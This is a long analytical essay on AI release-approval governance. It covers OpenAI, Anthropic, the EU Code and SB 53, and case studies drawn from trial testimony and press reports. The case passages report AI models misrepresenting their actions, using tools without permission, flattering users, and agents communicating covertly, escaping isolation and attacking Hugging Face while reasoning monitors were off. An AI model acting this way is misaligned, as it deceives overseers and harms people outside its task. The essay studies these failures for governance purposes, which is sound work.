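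The document is vague about who approves a model. A model with acceptable risk "may be approved". For more detail on deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the older framework that gives the decision to the chief executive. The advisory group's recommendations inform the written justification "as available and appropriate".

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. It points out that the new text does not make the advisory group responsible for judging capability levels and safeguards, and that OpenAI only "may" seek outside input. The new text is broader in other respects. It covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the older framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries. It also includes harmful manipulation, which the older framework leaves to other policies.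 But the criticism is fair on approval, because OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks the newer framework, which has less detail about who decides. It is unclear whether the reference to the older appendix makes that appendix's approval rules enforceable too.

### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI's strongest approval rules come from outside both frameworks. In October 2025, the company restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by OpenAI's nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for concessions, of which Not For Private Gain counts 20. One requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests when they make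 safety and security decisions. Another lets the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, require safeguards or even halt a release.

The committee's power to halt matters more for the sign-off than the power to reverse in the 2025 framework. If the chief executive cannot overrule the committee, the committee has a full veto. Its chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. The veto's scope is uncertain because it covers "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. If the company in the example described the choice between known customers and a launch to everyone as a commercial decision about market size, the committee's right to intervene would depend on contract language that the public has not seen.

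The mission rule instead excludes a reason from the decision. The approver in the earlier numerical example, who released at up to a 30 per cent chance of harm, would have to ignore the personal gain from meeting the date, which would lower the threshold to 20 per cent. It would not fall to 10 per cent, because an approver can follow the rule sincerely and still underestimate the harm without noticing. The mission also counts benefits to humanity, so a director who believes that an early release brings large benefits can argue for speed without mentioning shareholders.

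It is also unclear whom the rule binds. Not For Private Gain describes it as a duty of the directors in one place and of the corporation in another. A vice-president chosen by the chief executive to approve releases might not be a director. If the duty binds only directors, it applies to that vice-president's decision only when the board gets involved.

The two boards have almost the same members, which weakens the separation between the nonprofit and the company. The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. But in September 2026 every director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on both boards, so a majority that voted to remove the corporation's board would be removing itself. The agreements require at least one more director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, within a year of the restructuring. Ten months after the restructuring,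 OpenAI had not named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each.

The committee also depends on the corporation, which the agreements oblige to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. The Johnson Space Center's safety office was in a similar position, since it drew part of its money from the Shuttle programme. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Part-time members with few staff may leave much of the real authority to whoever prepares their papers.

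### Anthropic's two approvers

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, decide on releases together. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), effective from 8 July, centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months, covering its publicly available models and some internal ones. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then receive the draft and the comments, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created the Trust as a body of people with no financial stake in the company and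 gave it power to elect some of the directors.

In ordinary cases, the board and the Trust learn of the decision after the approvers have made it. They also receive the colleagues' criticisms with the report, which makes it harder for an approver to present a contested assessment as an agreed one. The procedure does not cover disagreement between the two approvers. If each must consent, the officer has a formal veto over the chief executive. But the policy does not specify who appoints or removes the officer, and the veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace the officer.

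Risk Reports also have their own schedule, so approving one is different from approving a release. When Anthropic launches a model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The officer's duties include approving "relevant" release decisions on the basis of the risk assessments. If the company in the example adopted this policy, it would have to decide whether its new software-writing model was significantly more capable than the last one. An employee worried about 1 October might prefer the company to decide that it was not.

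The officer's other duties include proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it in doubtful cases, reviewing major contracts for consistency with it, overseeing resources for it and receiving reports of violations. One person can therefore decide what a rule means, approve a release under it and receive the first complaint that the approval broke it. Anthropic has added some protection by letting staff report to someone outside the officer's chain of command and requiring that a board member be among those who receive complaints about the officer's own conduct.

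Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become its Responsible Scaling Officer. The 2026 policy doesn't name anyone to the post or require the officer to be free of research or product duties. A chief science officer is a better choice than a head of sales because he or she knows enough to question a test result. But a chief science officer also has a stake in the models under review, and a co-founder normally owns shares in the company. Whoever holds the post today, the policy's safeguard is that the chief executive shares the decision, but the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue.

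### When Anthropic's board and Trust must agree

The rewritten policy of February 2026 gave Anthropic's approvers more to judge. Under earlier versions, the company had committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable absolute level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to meet the industry standard by itself. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Risk Report must now explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. Approvers have far more room to be generous when they weigh risks against benefits than when they apply a fixed standard, so their independence matters more than it did.

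Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same danger. For example, suppose rivals' models give attackers a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and releasing one more model would raise it to 4.5 per cent. If the chance would be 3 per cent with the new model as the only one in the world, its absolute risk is 3 per cent, but its marginal risk is only half a percentage point.

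The argument can be correct, and a company with a launch date will find it attractive. But it depends on an estimate of rivals' safeguards, which the company knows less about than its own. Every developer can also use it. If ten companies each add half a point, they add five points in total, yet each can truthfully claim to have added very little. Anthropic's rule brings in approvers further from the launch when the company is probably most tempted to use the argument. OpenAI instead sets detailed conditions on the argument and keeps the same approver.

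The trigger is the weak point because the policy does not ask the board or the Trust to judge whether the comparison with rivals played a major role. In practice, that judgement may fall to the people who write and approve the report. They can avoid the extra approval by relying on the comparison less openly, or by finding that the absolute risk is low, which makes the comparison unnecessary. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's finding that subordinates withhold information from a superior who might overrule them. Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees, which offers some protection because they could object that a low figure for absolute risk looks too convenient.

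Anthropic also promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed, if it has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In that case, it could not argue that others would do it anyway. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a company under pressure to ship would have reason to reach that belief early.

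The chief executive and the officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board must approve them in consultation with the Trust. This is a firmer arrangement than OpenAI's, where the chief executive makes the final decision on amendments. Version 3.2, in April, gave the Trust new powers to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust still cannot stop an ordinary release under the policy.

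### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have described their approvers more briefly. Companies often revise these documents, so the 2025 versions show the kinds of arrangement they chose but may be out of date by late 2026.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils would review and approve the company's response plan when a model's test results reached a warning level. The framework's examples were the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A committee spreads the pressure across several people, so a head of product would have to win over more than one of them. It also spreads the responsibility, and a record of the council's approval does not show who was persuaded by the evidence and who simply went along.

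Microsoft's framework of the same month gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They would receive a recommendation arguing that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweighed any remaining risk. Of the approvers in these frameworks, Microsoft's have the job descriptions least tied to launch targets, because they run the governance programme rather than the product. Their independence from those targets still depends on who sets their pay and who can remove them.

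Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the research or product teams assessed the residual risk, joined by reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team could then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. This makes the model's builders its assessors, whereas the IIA's three-lines model would have a separate group challenge them. xAI's August 2025 framework was the least developed of the four on this point. The company said it intended to designate a risk owner responsible for reducing each major area of danger, which is a different job from approving a release.

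### What the EU Code and California's law require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

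Under that chapter of the Code, signatories should define who at every level of the company is responsible for systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale harm from these models. The Code presumes that the following arrangement is sufficient. A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's risk management. Executives who run core activities, such as research or product development, are responsible for the risks from those activities. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk management, including the risk assessments, and must not also be responsible for those core activities. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, gives the overseeing body assurance that the whole process is adequate.

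The Code therefore separates the executive in charge of assessment from the product, but expects the person who owns the risk to run the business that creates it. A manager who must answer for a danger has a reason to control it, and the three-lines model gives operating teams ownership of their risks for the same reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests the opposite, since that manager usually has a launch date to meet. The Code tries to offset this pressure through what it calls a healthy risk culture, including incentives and enough independence for risk staff to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. It lets each company decide who gives final approval, so that person may have commercial duties.

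OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible under the Code, and that subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI's published summary of how it complies does not identify an executive who monitors risk without also running research or products, though the full framework it keeps for the regulator may name one. Outside readers therefore cannot check whether the person monitoring risk is also involved in the launch.

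California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and the internal governance practices that ensure this happens. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

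The law does not specify who should approve a release or what other duties that person may have. A company could apparently name its head of product as the approver, as long as it described its process truthfully and followed it. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This could deter an executive from knowingly publishing a false figure, but it would do little about the sincere, gradual bias that Moore and colleagues describe, because a person who has come to believe a softened summary is acting in good faith.

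The table sets the two most detailed company arrangements beside the two sets of legal requirements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff write the reports and an advisory group judges them | Internal experts draft the report and colleagues comment | In the model arrangement, under an executive with no research or product duties | The company chooses and describes its process |
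| Who accepts residual risk | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company chooses | The company chooses |
| Who appoints them | Chief executive or designate appoints the advisory group | Policy does not state who appoints the officer | The company chooses | The company chooses |
| Whose consent a release needs beyond the approver's | Nobody's, under the 2025 framework | Board and Trust, if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Nobody's | Nobody's |
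| Who can overrule | Board may reverse; nonprofit's safety committee may halt | No stated power in ordinary cases | A board committee or similar body oversees, with no veto specified | No requirement |
| Who can change the company's rules | Chief executive, after the advisory group's recommendation | Board, in consultation with the Trust | The company, which must keep its framework up to date | The company, which must publish material changes |
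| Must the approver be free of commercial duties? | No | No | No | No |

Clauses like these establish who holds a power, but that power can go unused for years. OpenAI's chief executive is allowed to decide without the advisory group but may never have done so. The safety committee can halt any release, but it could still let a dangerous one through if the documents it receives leave out attackers who are willing to take their time.

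## What testimony, incidents and cancelled launches show about AI releases

In spring 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, heard testimony about how OpenAI approves its models. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, had sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of enriching themselves from a charity. Release approval was a side issue that came up because former colleagues accused Altman of dishonesty about safety reviews, and a jury that believed them might doubt the rest of what he said. The testimony is still unusually good evidence from inside an AI company because the witnesses took part in the events and were under oath.

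### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, began testing a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. New models were supposed to go first to the Deployment Safety Board, a joint board of the two companies that checked for major risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

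Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft at first denied his account. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Microsoft later acknowledged small tests with an early version of GPT-4, and the Times amended its article to say that Shaw "initially denied" the claims (copy on The Lowdown Blog, 2024). In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to a summary of it by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

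There is fairly strong evidence that a review was skipped, but little evidence about why. Kokotajlo's general explanation was that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first, which fits badly with a report that OpenAI advised Microsoft to wait. The case also differs from an ordinary override because Microsoft already had the model and could start without the board's consent, so the board could only respond afterwards. If Kokotajlo is right about what happened next, the board then accepted the risk by doing nothing, without anyone having to formally approve that decision.

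### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's directors could respond to a skipped review only if they knew about it. According to Madhyamam's summary, Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, learned of the Indian test informally after a board meeting, and not from Altman. According to the same summary, OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test when it took place. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from more junior staff. It is also unclear whether Altman was hiding the test from the directors or had not yet heard of it.

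The jury heard evidence from two former directors, McCauley and Helen Toner, Fortune (2026) reported. Toner testified that she learned that ChatGPT existed from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Toner experienced the lack of information directly, but she inferred Altman's motives, and a careless chief executive could have left the board just as uninformed.

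The most specific accusation came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In a video deposition, reported by Peters in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Murati said this was false. Such a false statement would be a form of reclassification, because nobody has to overrule the board if the people preparing the launch believe it has no say. Murati had first-hand knowledge of what Altman told her, but OpenAI's lawyers would have to confirm what the legal department had decided.

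In the exchanges that KTVU's *Live updates* quotes, Altman said "I was not trying to deceive the Board" and expressed regret for what he called misunderstandings. He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion" with the directors, who had dismissed him in November 2023, though he returned within days. When Musk's lawyer said McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", he replied that he was not aware of the accusation in those words. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he told the court he was honest and trustworthy. These general answers do not show what he told Murati about one model.

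Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, and asked him whether a list of Altman's alleged actions was consistent with OpenAI's mission and normal nonprofit behavior. According to a court report reposted by Sarkari Forms, the list included the complaint about Microsoft's GPT-4 test, and Schizer almost always answered no. He was judging conduct that other witnesses had described, so his testimony does not add evidence that it happened.

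On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The court therefore did not decide whether Altman misled Murati or the directors, or whether anyone wrongly skipped a safety review. A verdict on the merits might not have settled these questions either, since Musk's claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The other side still disputes the sworn testimony on these questions.

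Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Musk runs a competitor, and the former directors had to defend their decision to dismiss Altman. On the other side, Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that he owned a stake in the company worth more than $50 million. Achiam was not testifying as an assessor, but an assessor with a holding that large would gain from a successful launch even with a flat salary and an independent reporting line.

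### Reviews cut short or outweighed

OpenAI's assessors reviewed GPT-4o quickly for its launch in May 2024, and the company's leadership had the final decision under the first version of its Preparedness Framework. That July, The Washington Post reported that employees had felt pressure to finish the tests in time for the launch, and that staff had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. According to an article from The Verge copied on Techyes, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, while an unnamed representative acknowledged that it had compressed the review to a single week.

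A team that works nights can fit a month's planned tests into a week and record every one as complete, but it loses the chance to follow up a strange result. According to reports in 2025, testers had only days with OpenAI's o3, which would make this problem worse. People quoted in the reports blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation speeds up tests that somebody has already designed, but it helps less with finding out what to test for.

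The clearest example of a company overruling its testers comes from OpenAI itself. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had to weigh their impression against the favourable results, and it chose to rely on the results.

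OpenAI's account mentions no launch date that the company was afraid of missing and names no individual approver. The pressure it documents came from measurement, because user approval was easier to count than the testers' unease. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same imbalance, although here it affected how approvers weighed evidence rather than how they spent their time. OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block future ones. However, the testers' phrase "slightly off" was a poor statement of residual risk. They had not identified flattery as the problem, and an approver who stopped every launch over a remark that vague would release very little.

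In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments for changes to Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had usually examined these changes for risks to privacy and to users, and had to approve them before launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met them. Former employees told NPR that this would let products launch faster with less scrutiny. Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues, but according to the documents, it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety.

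Meta's automated reviewer is more independent than a person in one respect, because it gets no bonus for a launch. But its only information is what the product team enters in the questionnaire, and that team has a deployment target to meet. In terms of the earlier numerical example, Meta may have replaced a pressured assessor with a poorly informed one. The process mostly concerned changes to social media products rather than releases of new AI models, and NPR reported on the plan for it, not on a harmful launch that it had approved.

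### Two formal delays

The trial also produced evidence of approval being withheld. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified for the defence that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its questions or requests for data before the final review had delayed a release on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that nobody at the company had pushed back. KTVU reported that he told the court OpenAI had not, in his experience, put profit ahead of safety.

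OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. A two-day delay to a minor update and a two-month delay to the company's main product would each count as one formal request. Without these details, the lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee even when a delay hurts the business, or the committee may have requested only delays that hardly affected it.

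The informal delays may be the more important part of Kolter's testimony. By asking for more results, a committee can hold up a launch without having to refuse it and defend the refusal to colleagues on the board. A count of vetoes would miss these delays. The committee also sought information beyond what the company first gave it, which a part-time body with few staff could easily fail to do. Its questions still depend on what the first set of papers reveals. If it doesn't know that test sessions were limited to an hour, for example, it is unlikely to ask for longer ones.

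### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best documented case of a developer releasing a model it considered exceptionally dangerous. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. The slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading AI developer holding back a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

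OpenAI did delay its work, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. Monitoring alone increased the computing used for the monitored activity by roughly 20 per cent. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back longest. On 1 September, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went on sale on 3 September, which was 27 days after the first warning.

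OpenAI published much of the evidence behind the clearance. Astra had built a working attack that broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it could not solve its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none.

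The model refused 91.5 per cent of the hostile requests, so 8.5 per cent got past its own training. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to stop those, including software that screens requests and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. It also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement. OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient, but it did not identify who made that judgement or describe what its advisory group had recommended. Its internal testers were still carrying out a new round of attacks when it published that conclusion.

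The commercial pressure is easier to document here than in most cases. OpenAI wants to sell its models to companies that need to defend their networks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI is counting on this income and has made these sales a top priority for its new revenue chief, Dali Rajic. OpenAI therefore hoped to sell the same ability that made Astra dangerous. This gives the company a reason to release the model soon, but also to invest in safeguards, because few customers would buy a security product that attacked them.

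On 28 September, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than its two predecessors and, in simulations, carried out unrequested cyberattacks at significantly higher rates, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as its developer and users intend. The two organisations used different tests, so both sets of results can be correct, and the disagreement is not evidence that pressure had softened OpenAI's assessment. But an approver who read only OpenAI's results on 1 September would have been more reassured than one who could also have read the institute's.

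### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day the institute's study appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model had misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions and had used outside tools without asking permission. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for use in later versions.

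The day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its rival Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day. Astra was less prone than its predecessors to a problem customers care about, "laziness", which is the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between preventing laziness and keeping a model within its authorised scope. OpenAI turned down the more persistent model because it overstepped its instructions, which is hard to explain if launch dates alone determine releases.

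But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to hold back. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the same week. Altman had publicly supported a slowdown in AI development. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also apologised to Australia for its handling of an incident in which its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. Another embarrassing release could have harmed OpenAI more than a missed launch, especially as customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. OpenAI might have decided differently a year earlier, or about a model it needed more.

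Jain explained the decision to reporters, but OpenAI has not published who made it, or whether the advisory group, Altman or Kolter's committee was involved. Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the outcome. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted a way to find out how such decisions were made, and argued that they should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

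How strongly the cancellation suggests independence depends on that likelihood. The approver in the earlier numerical example, who gains personally from a launch and counts only half the harm, still refuses when the chance of harm is above 30 per cent. If GPT-6.1 Astra was clearly unfit for release, almost any approver would have stopped it, including one with a large bonus at stake. A refusal in a borderline case would be much stronger evidence of independence, but an outsider cannot tell whether this case was borderline.

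### Who kept the tests running before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release, and the usual sign-off did not apply. But people involved received warnings and decided to continue. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, a team at the company had noticed agents communicating as early as May but did not understand what it meant.

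On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability. They advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the weakness and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, after which the agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The company's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on these tests.

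Incident responders judged the danger on 27 June, and ten days later someone with authority over the tests let testing resume. OpenAI has not named that person or given the reasons, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had heard of the earlier warnings. The published sequence of events does not include a launch date. The advocacy group considers the attack foreseeable and avoidable, but that is easier to judge with all the warnings in view than it was for a responder who had seen only one or two.

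The wording of the June advice suggests that tests continued unless someone showed that a halt was necessary. OpenAI's August rules reverse this for the most serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A responder who is unsure about one of these alerts no longer has to argue for stopping an expensive experiment.

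In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and "aggressively moved forward" despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators detailed information about the incidents.

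California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, which leaves open whether staff recognized the signs. If they missed them, the failure was one of assessment, and an approver with no stake in the schedule would have done no better. If they understood the signs and ignored them, somebody accepted a risk on behalf of the public, perhaps to keep development on schedule. The state attributes what happened to OpenAI's culture, but it would need messages or testimony from the people involved to show that this culture affected the decision to resume on 7 July.

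OpenAI disputes this account. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Pusateri pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports published since the attack, and said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on responding to misbehaving models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI did not say in either statement who decided to continue.

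### Why nobody can count these cases

Each of these failures and refusals became public because somebody had a reason to reveal it, so comparing their totals could be misleading.

| Case | What became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | A test without prior review | A former employee, then journalists and a competitor's lawsuit |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | A compressed review | Employees who spoke to a newspaper |
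| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A launch despite testers' doubts | OpenAI's own account, after users had noticed the flattery |
| Meta's reviews, 2025 | A plan to automate most of them | Internal documents obtained by a broadcaster |
| Safety committee's delays | Two formal requests and other delays | A witness for OpenAI's defence |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | A delay followed by a release | OpenAI's announcements |
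| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A cancelled release | A newspaper report that OpenAI confirmed |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Tests resumed after warnings | The victim's disclosure, then OpenAI's reports |

Employees who believe a review went well have no reason to call a journalist, so leaks are mostly about failures. Companies choose which decisions to announce, and a cancelled launch makes them look careful. Kolter's testimony shows how much disclosure can depend on the occasion. In November 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, when OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it put profit first, Kolter told a court about two formal requests.

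Some failures never become public. Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the clause from its standard paperwork after the agreements became public. But others with similar knowledge may have signed and kept quiet, and those who spoke were probably the most alarmed.

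The same public record can come from approvers who heed objections at very different rates. Suppose assessors at each of two companies object to 20 releases. The approver at the first company refuses 18 of the releases and overrides the other two objections. Employees leak both overrides, and the company announces two of the refusals. The approver at the second company refuses two releases and overrides 18 objections. Employees leak two of the overrides, and the company announces both refusals. The public sees two overrides and two refusals at each company, although the first approver heeded objections nine times as often as the second.

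The same difficulty affects comparisons between real companies. Seven of the eight cases in the table concern OpenAI, which has had a public boardroom crisis, a lawsuit from a co-founder and many outspoken former employees. Other developers may have more candid approvals, or their people may have been forced to talk less often. To tell which is true, an outsider would need to know how many releases each company's assessors objected to and what the approver did each time. No AI company publishes this information.

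## Military rules for accepting risk, and how they fare under schedule pressure

The US armed forces publish rules on who may accept how much risk, so outsiders can at least see who has that authority. Under most of these rules, the person who accepts the risk also runs the programme or mission that a refusal would delay. There is a serious argument for this arrangement.

### Why the mission's owner might be the right approver

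Suppose an army unit in combat loses four soldiers a month on average because its radios are slow. New radios would cut this to one, but a fault in them will probably kill one more soldier a month for the three months engineers need to fix it. The unit's commander can expect 12 deaths in that time if the unit waits for the repair, and six if it takes the radios now. A safety officer who answers only for deaths caused by the new radios would count none if the unit waits and three if it doesn't, and so recommends waiting.

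The commander knows the consequences of delay and is responsible for deaths caused by either the delay or the accepted risk. A commander can also reduce the risk in ways an outside approver cannot, for instance by keeping some old radios as a backup. A risk accepted by one named person is harder to disown later than one accepted by a committee.

The argument holds only if the owner is accountable for both outcomes. A field commander is, because the same soldiers are in danger either way. A programme manager, who develops and buys the radios, faces trouble at the next budget review if they are late, while the fault may kill someone years later, when another manager has the job. The programme manager is therefore more like the approver in the earlier numerical example, who gained from meeting the date and counted only half the harm. The main American safety standard leaves most acceptance decisions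 to the people who buy equipment and gives a smaller role to the people who will fight with it.

### One hazard under the safety standard

The Department of Defense grades safety hazards under MIL-STD-882E, a standard from 2012. The current text is the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). According to a briefing by DeLuca, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, and the Air Force planned to write a successor if the group recommended one.

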